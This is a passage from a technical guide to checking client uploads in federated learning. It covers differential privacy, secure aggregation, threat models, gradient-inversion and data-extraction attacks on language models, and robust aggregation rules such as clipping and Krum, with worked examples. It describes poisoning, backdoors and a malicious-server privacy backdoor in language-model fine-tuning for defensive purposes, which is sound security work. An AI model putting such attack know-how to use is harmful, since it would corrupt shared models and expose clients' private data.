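# Checking client uploads in federated learning for poisoning and faults when noise or encryption hides them

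## How federated learning works and how uploads are protected

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server sends the current model to participating devices or organisations (*clients*). Each client trains it further on its own data and returns the result, and the server combines the results. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Google's uses include next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android phones. The paper also mentions speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and projects in which hospitals or banks train a model together while each keeps its own records.

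Since the raw data never reaches the server, the operator has to trust the clients' work. Some clients malfunction, and others may belong to people who want to damage the model. The operator can guard against both by inspecting what each client sends, its *upload*, before using it. But an upload can reveal a lot about the client's data, so clients add random noise to it or encrypt it. How much the operator can still detect depends on the details of the training procedure and of that protection.

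### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) set out FederatedAveraging, which remains one of the most popular federated learning algorithms. The model's parameters at the start of round $t$ form a vector $w_t$ of $d$ numbers. A simple digit-recognition network in the paper's experiments had 199,210 parameters, and Google's newest system has trained keyboard models with up to 10 million.

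1. The server picks a group of clients and sends each of them $w_t$. On phones, the candidates are devices that happen to be charging and on wifi.
2. Client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples by gradient descent, that is, by many small changes to the parameters that each reduce the error. It ends up with its own version, $w^k$.
3. The client sends back the difference $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$. This vector of $d$ numbers is the upload.
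4. The server averages the uploads, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the result to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_k n_k.$$

In the original version, clients sent all of $w^k$ rather than its difference from $w_t$. Both give the same new model, because the averaging weights sum to one and every client started from the same $w_t$. The difference is more useful for checking uploads, since its length measures how far the client would move the model on its own.

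Two features of real deployments make uploads harder to check. Honest clients have different data, such as what each person types, so their uploads differ too. This is called *heterogeneity*. Each phone also takes part only rarely. Daly and colleagues report that training a Japanese keyboard model took 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices each, with 8.5 million different devices contributing over 38 days. Each device therefore took part a little over twice on average, which leaves little history to judge it by.

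### Why a plain average is fragile

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one client can control a weighted average completely. Let the server compute $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from uploads $V_1, \dots, V_n$, with any non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, and let $U$ be any vector at all. If the last client sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big),$$

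the other terms cancel and the server obtains exactly $U$. Take one parameter and four equally weighted clients. Three honest uploads of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 sum to 3; a fourth upload of −23 brings the average to −5.

The proof assumes a client that knows every other client's upload, but a client can damage the average without that knowledge. Among 1,000 equally weighted clients, one upload a million times longer than usual shifts the average by a thousand times the usual length, and a software bug can produce such an upload. The server could give the bad client a weight of zero, but, as Blanchard and colleagues remark, it would first need to identify that client.

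Bad uploads differ in cause and aim. A *faulty client* sends a wrong upload by accident. *ASMR* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, lists broken devices, transmission errors and faulty image acquisition as causes. For example, a hospital's slide scanner may start to smear images, and the hospital then trains on them as usual. Such a fault can lower the model's accuracy gradually over many rounds, and nobody notices unless they know how accurate the model should have been.

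*Poisoning* is deliberate corruption of the shared model through a client's data or its upload. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) defines untargeted poisoning as an attack meant only to make the model worse at its main task. In the textbook case, a client trains normally and then reverses the sign of its upload, which pushes the model away from where training would take it.

A *backdoor* is poisoning that changes the model's behavior only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) gives the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. The attacker in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) wants high accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor task, so an operator who watches only the model's overall accuracy will see nothing wrong.

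An upload does not show whether the client intended harm. *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) groups sign-reversal attacks with clients that send random parameters because their data pipeline or training failed, and calls them all malfunctioning clients. That grouping seems right for deciding whether to leave an upload out of the average, but whether to repair or ban the client depends on intent.

### Differential privacy, clipping and noise

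The usual standard for how much a result may reveal about any one contributor is *differential privacy*. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output, for instance a model trained with added noise. $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two *adjacent* datasets $D$ and $D'$ (one contains a single contribution that the other lacks) and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

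$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta$ near zero, one person's participation can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and with $\varepsilon = 4.6$ it is about 100. The parameter $\delta$ is a small allowance for outcomes that break this bound. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of systems that combine encryption with this kind of noise, put it far below one divided by the number of records. The pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ is called the *privacy budget*, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. A small stated $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee that a real system is private, because mistakes can occur in turning the mathematics into software. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) describe common ones in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy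 Guarantees*, written for the US standards agency NIST.

Meeting the inequality in federated learning takes two steps. The first is *clipping*, which scales down any upload longer than a bound $C$:

$$\Delta_k' = \Delta_k \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\Big),$$

where $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$ is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. With $C = 1$, an upload of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and keeps its direction, while one of length 0.4 passes unchanged. After clipping, adding or removing one client changes the sum of the uploads by at most $C$.

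The second step is Gaussian noise: somebody adds to each of the $d$ coordinates of the sum an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. *DP-LAC* (2026) writes $\sigma = zC$, where $z$ is the *noise multiplier*. For a single release, a standard formula that Capano and colleagues give amounts to

$$\sigma = \frac{C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

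so that $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ call for noise of about $4.8\,C$ in every coordinate.

Training releases a new model every round, and each release uses up some of the privacy budget. Over many rounds, adding up the $\varepsilon$ of each one would give a total too large to be useful. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) used a tighter accounting method that takes advantage of the random choice of clients. For a million users, with about a thousand per round and $z = 1$, their bound on $\varepsilon$ is 1.17 after one round and 1.28 after a thousand rounds.

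A low bound $C$ distorts honest uploads, while a high one requires more noise. McMahan and colleagues chose $C$ by trying out values. In their best-known run, with 763,430 users, about 5,000 per round, and $C = 15$, the noise on the averaged upload had a standard deviation of 0.003 per coordinate. Next-word accuracy was an estimated 17.49% at $\varepsilon = 4.6$, compared with 17.62% without noise.

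Clipping also limits the harm an unbounded upload can do, provided it actually happens. In the 2017 algorithm, each client clips its own upload, so a malicious client can skip the step. A server that can read the uploads can easily clip them again. If they are encrypted, the server needs some proof of their length.

### What the guarantee covers, and who adds the noise

The inequality does not specify what counts as a single contribution. Under *record-level* privacy, adjacent datasets differ in one training example, and clients clip the gradient of each example during training. Under *client-level* privacy, they differ in all the data one client holds, and clients clip the whole upload. McMahan and colleagues point out that protecting each example separately is not enough for a keyboard, because one user may contribute thousands of examples and may type the same sensitive phrase several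 times. Of the 22 systems that Capano and colleagues surveyed, only 27% offer client-level privacy. Record-level privacy can be a sensible choice when the clients are hospitals, where the people to protect are patients. It also makes uploads easier to check, because it limits what one record can change but does not guarantee that the combined effect of thousands of corrupted records stays hidden.

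Who adds the noise determines what the server can read. With *central* noise, clients send clipped uploads that the server can read, and the server adds noise after combining them. With *local* noise, each client adds the full amount of noise before sending its upload. With *distributed* noise, each client adds a small share, and encryption lets the server read only the total. The variances of independent noise terms add, so $n$ shares with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ sum to noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The table compares the three for the same $\sigma$.

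| Noise | On each upload | On the sum of $n$ uploads | What the server can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | none | $\sigma$ | every upload |
| Local | $\sigma$ | $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ | every upload, with its noise |
| Distributed | $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ | $\sigma$ | only the noisy sum |

With 10,000 clients, local noise leaves the sum a hundred times noisier than either alternative. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, therefore calls client-level privacy through local noise currently impractical across phones, and notes that systems with local noise provide record-level guarantees instead. Local noise also makes uploads harder to check, because one of the attacks in *Beyond Parameter Space* adds Gaussian noise to the client's parameters before sending them. An honest client with local noise does the same, and differs only in the size of $\sigma$ and the reason for adding the noise.

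### Secure aggregation

Distributed noise requires the server to see the sum of the clients' uploads without seeing any individual upload. *Secure aggregation* is a family of cryptographic protocols that make this possible. The basic design protects clients against an *honest-but-curious* server, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it receives.

An example with three clients, holding the numbers 4, 7 and 5, illustrates the main trick. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count and negative results wrap around. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number between 0 and 99: clients 1 and 2 on 38, clients 1 and 3 on 91, and clients 2 and 3 on 60. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the shared number to its own value and the other client subtracts it.

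- Client 1 sends 4 + 38 + 91 = 133, which becomes 33.
- Client 2 sends 7 − 38 + 60 = 29.
- Client 3 sends 5 − 91 − 60 = −146, which becomes 54.

The server adds 33, 29 and 54 to get 116, and keeps the last two digits, 16. This is the true sum, 4 + 7 + 5, because each mask was added once and subtracted once. Each message is a uniformly random number on its own, so the server can't learn anything about a client's value from that client's message alone.

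A real upload has $d$ coordinates, so each pair of clients would have to agree on millions of random numbers, which would be slow. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) explains that each pair instead derives a short random seed from a key exchange, and both clients expand it into the same long mask. Before masking, clients round their uploads to whole numbers. The modulus is large, typically $2^{32}$ or more, so that the sum does not wrap round by accident.

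Dropouts are the main complication. If client 3 loses its connection before sending, the other two messages sum to 62 instead of 11, since the masks they share with it no longer cancel. Clients therefore give one another pieces of their secrets beforehand, so that the server can rebuild the missing masks if enough clients remain. But if a client was only late, the rebuilt masks would expose its upload when it arrived. So, as *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes, each client adds another private mask, which the server can remove only for clients that finished. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the original protocol can handle up to a third of the devices dropping out, with less than twice the normal communication.

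Google has partly replaced masks with another way to hide uploads. Its earlier system for the Gboard keyboard combined secure aggregation with distributed noise. In the newer system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data instead of training on it themselves. Only a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a server whose running program outsiders can verify, can decrypt the data. The model is trained and the noise is added inside this environment. In live use, an English keyboard model trained this way matched the existing one with a privacy budget a third as large. Clients send no parameter vectors in this design, so any check would have to examine the data itself, as part of the program running inside the environment.

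Hiding uploads from the server makes them harder to check. A check looks for differences between one upload and the rest, but privacy protections are meant to hide those differences, whether they come from a patient with a rare disease or from the green cars in an attacker's training data. Secure aggregation hides each individual upload completely, which, as *SAFELearning* (2021) observes, lets an attacker submit any parameters. Local noise lets the server see only a distorted version of each upload, and a stronger privacy guarantee lowers the limit on how well any test can tell bad uploads from good ones. Central noise lets the server check uploads without distortion but gives clients no protection from the server.

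## Deciding what to catch and what the server may see

A check on uploads begins with a written *threat model*: a statement of which attackers and accidents the system has to withstand, and of what each party may learn about the others. A test that copes with 20 cooperating attackers among 100 clients may be too weak for one deployment and a waste of effort in another. The threat model should answer five questions, with numbers where possible:

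1. Who could send a bad upload on purpose, and can they change only a client's data or also its software?
2. How many clients could they control, and would those clients cooperate?
3. Which faults occur without any attacker, and how many clients could one fault affect?
4. Who may read an individual upload?
5. What may the model reveal, both to the public and to the clients who receive every intermediate version?

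### How many clients an attacker can control

Researchers have long assumed very powerful attackers. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) noted that attackers controlled up to 25% of clients in leading attack papers and up to 50% in defence papers. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean about 250 million phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimates of how many clients an attacker could control depend on what the attacker can reach. In *data poisoning*, the attacker changes only the client's data, and the client's normal software still computes the upload, which limits the damage. In *model poisoning*, the attacker breaks into the device and can send any vector, but breaking into devices is expensive. The researchers put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. They based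 these figures on surveys and conversations with practitioners, not on counts of real attackers. Two of the four researchers worked at Google.

Controlling even 0.01% of a billion phones means controlling 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of about $25 per phone. The attacker would also have to pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Someone with that access might earn more from bank fraud. Controlling 25% of the phones would cost over $6 billion.

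These percentages mean very few malicious uploads per round. The Japanese keyboard model mentioned earlier used 6,500 phones a round. If an attacker controlled 0.01% of the phones, the average round would contain 0.65 malicious uploads, and about half of the rounds would contain none. A check that wrongly flagged 1% of honest uploads would flag about 65 honest phones per round.

Even so few clients can do damage if the server takes a plain average. In the paper's experiments on handwritten characters, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, and model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it to 73.4%. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the plain average as highly robust, but a ten-point loss seems inconsistent with that. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With robust aggregation, poisoning by even 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings,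 and clipping protected the model about as well as far more elaborate rules. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also worked well against data poisoning. These results cover only attacks on overall accuracy, so they don't show how few clients a backdoor would need.

The estimates also assume that the operator keeps out fake clients. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, describe two lines of research. In one, an attacker hijacks under 1% of the real clients. In the other, over 10% of all clients are fakes, such as phones simulated on one computer. They consider Gboard and Siri well protected against fakes, but apps built on third-party federated learning software may not be. Suppose a hijacked device costs $1 and one device in a hundred runs the target app. An attacker would then have to hijack 10,000 devices to get 100 real clients, at a cost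 of $10,000, but could run 100 fake clients on any 100 hijacked devices for $100.

Fake clients do less harm than hijacked ones, because the attacker has no real data to imitate. Mozaffari and colleagues tested attacks on a ten-class image classifier, trained by a server that took the median of each coordinate instead of the average. When 20% of the clients were malicious, fake clients lowered accuracy to 33%, and hijacked clients lowered it to 11%, close to random guessing. A mixture of 5 hijacked clients and 244 fake ones also lowered it to 11%, at an assumed cost of $500 instead of $20,000. These prices are rough, but they are a reason to estimate what an attacker would pay to add one more client, since stricter registration may protect the model better than a more sophisticated test.

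One person may control all the malicious clients, so it is safest to assume, as Shejwalkar and colleagues do, that these clients can share data and coordinate their uploads.

The number of faulty clients needs a separate estimate. An attacker must spend resources on each client, but one bad app release can break every phone of a certain model on the same day. A test that relies on bad uploads being a small minority could then treat the broken phones as normal. The threat model should therefore record the largest group of clients that share the same software or equipment.

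### What a readable upload reveals

Whether the server should read individual uploads depends on what it could learn from them. In *gradient inversion*, someone who knows the model tries to find the training data that would have produced an upload. This gets harder as the client trains on more examples, or for more steps, before uploading. Several papers from 2026 show that gradient inversion can still work in settings where earlier methods failed.

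*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs text from a single client's gradient. The client trained Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model with about 4 billion parameters, on passages of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). The reconstructions scored 98.8% for token overlap with the original text when the client had trained on one passage and 92.2% when it had trained on eight. With EmbeddingGemma-300M, a smaller model, the score was 90.8% for one passage and 60.3% for sixteen.

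They then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each coordinate of the larger model's gradient, which hardly affects the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The score was still 71.1% for one passage, but only 19.4% for eight. A score near 20% probably means little, since an older method that did poorly throughout these tests scored about 23% on sixteen passages with the smaller model.

Images can leak even when the client trains for many steps before it sends its upload. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, reconstructed small colour photographs from uploads that each combined 100 or 250 training steps. The typical pixel error was about 5% of the brightness range after 100 steps (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 26.5 dB) and about 7% after 250 (23.2 dB). The networks were small, with four layers.

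Sending fewer parameters helps somewhat. Many projects now adapt a large existing model with *LoRA*, which trains only small added matrices, so the upload contains far fewer numbers. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct training images from LoRA uploads for ViT-Small, an image model. They recovered images at 25.9 dB when the client had trained on one image and 21.0 dB when it had trained on four. The reconstructions were much weaker with batches of 16 or 32. They also stayed below 14 dB, an error of over 20%, when a client trained on 16 images over several steps.

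These results depended on extra trainable parameters that the server added to the model's design. Without them, the score for a single image was 15.8 dB. Badiya and colleagues still call this server honest-but-curious because it discloses the design. Clients might reasonably disagree, so the threat model should specify who chooses the architecture and who reviews it.

### What other clients can learn from the sum

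Each client receives the model before and after a round, so it can often work out the average of the other clients' uploads. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary participant can recover whole sentences from that average. Secure aggregation does not protect against this attack because it hides only the individual uploads, which the attacker doesn't need.

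In the main test, four other clients each trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and produced no false ones. Earlier methods recovered no sentence exactly in any of the tests. The new method recovered more from smaller averages, between 90.6% and 100% with 32 sentences of up to eight tokens. The paper's headline figure, 80.2%, is for larger averages, with up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension (the number of values it uses to represent each token). With 512 short sentences in the average, the rate fell to between 41% and 43%, and it approached zero as the amount of text grew.

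The method works best on one family of model designs. On GPT-2, which has a different design, a reduced version of the method proposed 57 sentences, of which 38 were exact. Longer texts also caused errors. When emails were cut off at 96 tokens, only two thirds of the proposed sentences were correct.

Clipping had no effect on recovery, but every amount of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced exact recovery to zero. Stronger attacks may still overcome this noise. DAGER, an earlier method for recovering text, failed completely once the gradient contained a little noise, but Kalikman and colleagues later recovered a single passage at the same noise level with a score of 97.4%. An operator should therefore rely on a calculated privacy guarantee rather than on the failure of current attacks.

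The result matters much more for a small group of hospitals than for a phone keyboard. If 6,500 phones each contributed one 16-token sentence, the average would combine 104,000 tokens. The largest combination in the paper had 65,536 tokens, and the attack already recovered almost nothing at large sizes. Ten hospitals fine-tuning a language model on short notes could easily fall within the range where the attack worked.

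### Servers that break the rules

A malicious server can also alter the model it sends out so that the clients' uploads reveal more. In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) argue that such attacks are limited in practice because those that extract a lot of data are easy to notice. Some add a layer to the network, but standard client software rejects or ignores the layer if it expects a fixed design. Others change the parameters by hand, which leaves visible patterns.

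SEER, the hardest attack to notice at the time, hides its changes through ordinary optimisation. Wang and Li point out that it relies on batch normalisation, which rescales each example using the other examples in its batch. Many newer models don't use batch normalisation, and it often works badly in federated learning. SEER also needs clients to upload after a single training step, because longer training overwrites the server's changes.

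They also propose a test that clients can run themselves. The client trains briefly on 128 of its examples and looks for abnormal changes in the model's parameters. In an attack on ResNet-18, an image classifier, the warning statistic reached almost 10<sup>11</sup>, compared with less than 4,000 in an honestly trained model. The test took under a second, though on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The published numbers for attacked models cover only one easily spotted attack, so they are weak evidence that the test would catch a subtle one.

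A year later, *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported an attack that avoids several of these obstacles. A malicious server fine-tuned language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, with ten clients that used secure aggregation. The targeted client held 800 examples and trained for 16 steps with a batch size of 50. According to the paper's summary, the server recovered 59% to 79% of these examples, although the lowest individual result was 53%. The copies were almost exact with the simplest training algorithm, but were often garbled paraphrases with AdamW, the usual choice for language models.

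The attack needs no batch normalisation and works over many training steps. The harmful part is a small add-on module of the kind clients expect to receive when fine-tuning a language model, so rejecting unexpected layers would not be enough. Shi and colleagues found that the model's accuracy hardly changed, but careful inspection of the parameters might still reveal the module.

Wang and Li conclude that malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems. That now looks too optimistic, at least for language models, although they are right that clients should inspect what they receive. In this particular attack, the server sent its target a different module from the one it sent everyone else, so a simple precaution would work against it. Ten hospitals could compare fingerprints of their files and notice the difference. Phone users would need a public record of each released model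 and software that automatically checks their copy against it.

Client-side checks cannot detect a server that sends the correct model and analyses the uploads afterwards. The threat model should therefore treat readable uploads like the training data, with the same limits on access and retention.

### Official guidance

In a 2025 *TechDispatch* paper on federated learning, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, welcomes the fact that raw data stays with its owner but warns that attackers may infer personal information from the gradients or weights that clients share. The Supervisor also notes that bias and poor data are harder to detect when nobody can see all the data, and recommends protecting the whole system, not only the server. An operator in Europe would be wise to treat uploads as personal data unless an assessment shows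 otherwise.

NIST covers privacy and poisoning in separate documents. In its guidelines on differential privacy, Near and colleagues advise anyone evaluating a guarantee to check not only ε but also whose contribution the guarantee protects and whom the participants have to trust with unprotected data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the agency's catalogue of attacks and defences, warns that determined attackers can get around robust aggregation rules. It adds that clipping and noise reduce the harm from poisoning without removing it, and usually lower accuracy. Neither document sets a required ε or a maximum share of malicious clients, so the operator has to choose and justify both.

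### Phones and hospitals compared

The table answers the five questions for two typical deployments, a keyboard on millions of phones and a medical model trained by ten hospitals under contract. Some answers come from the studies above, and others are reasonable starting points that an operator should adjust.

| Question | Millions of phones | Ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Who might attack? | Strangers with hijacked phones or fake accounts | An employee, or an intruder in one hospital's network |
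| How many clients? | Up to 0.01% with altered software or 0.1% with altered data; over 10% if fakes can register | Usually none; a single one is already 10% |
| Would they cooperate? | Yes, if one person controls them | Unlikely, unless a shared supplier is compromised |
| What faults are likely? | A bad app release that affects many phones at once | A failing scanner, or a change in how staff label images |
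| How much history is there? | A few uploads per phone | An upload from every hospital in every round |
| Who may read an upload? | Preferably nobody | Perhaps a coordinator whom all ten trust |
| Whom should privacy protect? | Each user, with all of their data | Each patient |
| What can other clients learn? | Little from an average over thousands of phones | Possibly whole sentences from the other nine |
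| What follows an alarm? | The server leaves out the upload | Someone calls the hospital |

Percentages can mislead in the hospital case, because one compromised client out of ten is already 10% of the group, a thousand times the 0.01% estimate for phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective in groups of organisations, even when the server took a plain average, but they tested groups of 50. They also consider model poisoning unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain the software. A contract may deter a hospital from cheating, but it does not stop someone who has broken into its network.

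Among hospitals, faults are probably more common than poisoning, and they are easier to investigate. The coordinator can check for changes by comparing a hospital's latest upload with its earlier ones. But honest hospitals can differ a great deal from one another. A children's hospital may send unusual uploads in every round because it treats children, and a test that compares it with only nine others could easily flag it as faulty by mistake.

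Dataset size causes a similar difficulty. A strict limit on data per client does little harm on phones, where it mainly affects a few very heavy users. Among ten hospitals, the largest may legitimately hold many times as many scans as the smallest, and the same limit would discard much of the best data. The hospitals can instead agree in advance on how much weight each one gets, based on records they can audit.

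Some systems, such as a city's traffic cameras, fit neither column. The cameras may number in the thousands, like phones, but lack the account checks that keep fake clients out of a large keyboard app. Mozaffari and colleagues use these cameras as their example of devices that attackers can rent cheaply. The operator of such a system should plan for more than 10% malicious clients, or improve registration before training begins.

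## Choosing a test for uploads the server can read

A test for bad uploads compares each upload with a reference, which can be a fixed limit, the other uploads from the same round, a gradient the server computed on its own data, the client's earlier uploads, or the behavior of a healthy model. The choice of reference largely determines which bad uploads the test misses. For example, comparing an upload with others from the same round stops working when too many of them are bad, and comparing it with the client's earlier uploads misses a client that was bad from the start.

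Researchers published most of the basic tests between 2017 and 2024, and newer designs mostly recombine them. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes 17 defences with their formulas and assumptions. In all of the experiments below, clients sent uploads without privacy noise. Adding that noise would weaken every one of these tests.

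To compare the rules, suppose seven clients each send one number: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 5.0 and 5.2. The last two clients are malicious. The honest uploads average 1.0, but the plain average of all seven is 2.17.

### Validity and length

The checks that take the least computation should run first, because malformed input can break the others. The server confirms that an upload has the right number of coordinates, that the client started from the current model, and that every value is a finite number. If a software fault produces a "not a number" value (NaN) in one coordinate, that coordinate of the average becomes NaN for every client. Any comparison with NaN counts as false, so a rule that rejects uploads longer than the limit will let an upload containing NaN through. Accepting only uploads whose length is within the limit avoids this.

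The server should also cap the number of training examples a client may claim, since FederatedAveraging weights uploads by that number. If 999 clients report 100 examples each and one client reports a million, that client gets 91% of the total weight, even if the server clips its upload.

Clipping, with the formula given earlier, defends against malicious clients as well as helping with privacy. If $m$ of $n$ equally weighted clients are malicious, they can contribute at most $mC/n$ to the average. The server can fix $C$ in advance or calculate it from the uploads, such as by taking their median length. In the example the median length is 1.1, and clipping to it lowers the average from 2.17 to 1.01.

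That result makes the method look better than it is, because the malicious uploads happened to point in the right direction. If they had been −5.0 and −5.2, clipping would have shortened each to −1.1, and the average would have been 0.39.

Clipping also doesn't stop malicious clients from coordinating. Suppose 100 clients all send uploads of length $C$, and the 90 honest uploads are mutually orthogonal. The honest uploads sum to a vector of length $\sqrt{90}\,C$, or about $9.5C$, while ten identical malicious uploads sum to a longer vector, of length $10C$. Honest uploads normally align more than this, but they align less as the clients' data become more different.

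Zhang and colleagues report that clipping can suppress backdoor attacks without hurting the model's overall performance. They also describe later attacks in which malicious clients train their uploads to stay within the length limit. Clipping is therefore a sensible first layer to which other tests can be added.

Some systems refine the length limit. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) describes AdaClip as setting extremely large values to zero to guard against corrupted data, then clipping what remains to a limit that adapts to the clients' usual lengths. SignGuard rejects uploads that are much shorter or much longer than the median. The lower limit helps find faults, since a client whose training never ran may upload only zeros.

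### Distance to the other uploads

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, picks the upload that lies closest to its neighbours. The operator first assumes a number $f$ of malicious clients. Each upload $V_i$ then gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n - f - 2$ uploads nearest to $V_i$. The server uses the upload with the lowest score and discards all the others. With seven clients and $f = 2$, each score covers the three nearest uploads:

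| Upload | Three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14 |
| 5.0 | 5.2, 1.2, 1.1 | 0.04 + 14.44 + 15.21 = 29.69 |
| 5.2 | 5.0, 1.2, 1.1 | 0.04 + 16.00 + 16.81 = 32.85 |

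Three uploads tie at 0.06. Blanchard and colleagues break ties in favour of the client with the lowest number, so the server uses 0.9.

Counting only near neighbours keeps extreme values from affecting the scores of honest clients. If the score included every upload, some malicious clients could send extreme values to shift the centre of the group, and another could place its own upload there and get the best score.

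Krum comes with a proof, but under a demanding condition. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $r$ the typical distance between an honest upload and $g$. Krum's choice points roughly the right way on average if $2f + 2 < n$ and $\eta\, r < \lVert g \rVert$, where

$$\eta = \sqrt{2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n - 2f - 2}\right)}.$$

For seven clients with two malicious, $\eta$ is about 7.3. The honest uploads in the example lie about 0.14 from their average of 1.0, and 7.3 × 0.14 is slightly more than 1.0, so they narrowly miss the condition. With 100 clients and 20 malicious, $\eta$ is about 36, and honest uploads would have to agree to within a thirty-sixth of the gradient's length. The condition also becomes harder to meet near the end of training, because gradients shrink while the differences between clients remain. When the condition fails, Krum may still choose well, as it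 does in the seven-client example, but the proof no longer applies.

Krum also favors uploads that are close together, whatever the reason. If the last two clients had both sent 1.2, three uploads would have been identical, with a score of only 0.01 each, and the server would have chosen 1.2, at the edge of the honest range. In a round with 6,500 phones, Krum would discard 6,499 uploads. *Multi-Krum* uses more of them by averaging several low-scoring uploads. In the original example, averaging three gives exactly 1.0.

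The *coordinate-wise median* handles each parameter separately and takes the middle value. The *trimmed mean* sorts the values $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ of a parameter, drops the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest, and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n - 2m} \sum_{i=m+1}^{n-m} x_{(i)}.$$

The table shows each rule's output for the example and for the same example with the signs of the malicious values reversed. The correct answer is 1.0 in both cases.

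| Rule | With 5.0 and 5.2 | With −5.0 and −5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.17 | −0.74 |
| Clipping to the median length, then averaging | 1.01 | 0.39 |
| Krum, $f = 2$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Median | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean, $m = 2$ | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The median and the trimmed mean are fast and don't compare uploads in pairs. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) measured about 0.02 seconds for each rule on a small image task and 0.7 seconds for Krum. The gap widens with more clients. For 6,500 phones and a model with 10 million parameters, Krum has to compare 21 million pairs of uploads on every parameter.

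Both rules can discard changes that only a few honest clients send. Suppose 10% of keyboard users type in a certain dialect, and only their phones change a particular parameter, by 1.0. The plain average moves the parameter by 0.1, but the median leaves it unchanged in every round, just as it would if those 10% were attackers inserting a backdoor.

It also does not reliably stop the backdoor. In *STAR-FL*, Tabassum and Wu (2026) trained image classifiers with 20 clients, of whom 30% were malicious and half took part in each round. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack success rate was 77.5% with a plain average, 68.9% with the trimmed mean and 66.0% with the median. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the median lowered attack success from 52% to 34%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 59% to 43%. The clients' data differed in that test,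 so one would expect a median to discard useful information.

### Removing uploads or limiting their influence

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) classifies defences by whether they remove all or part of an upload, give it less weight, or change it. In practice the operator chooses between filtering, which excludes an upload entirely, and limiting influence, which keeps every upload but restricts its effect.

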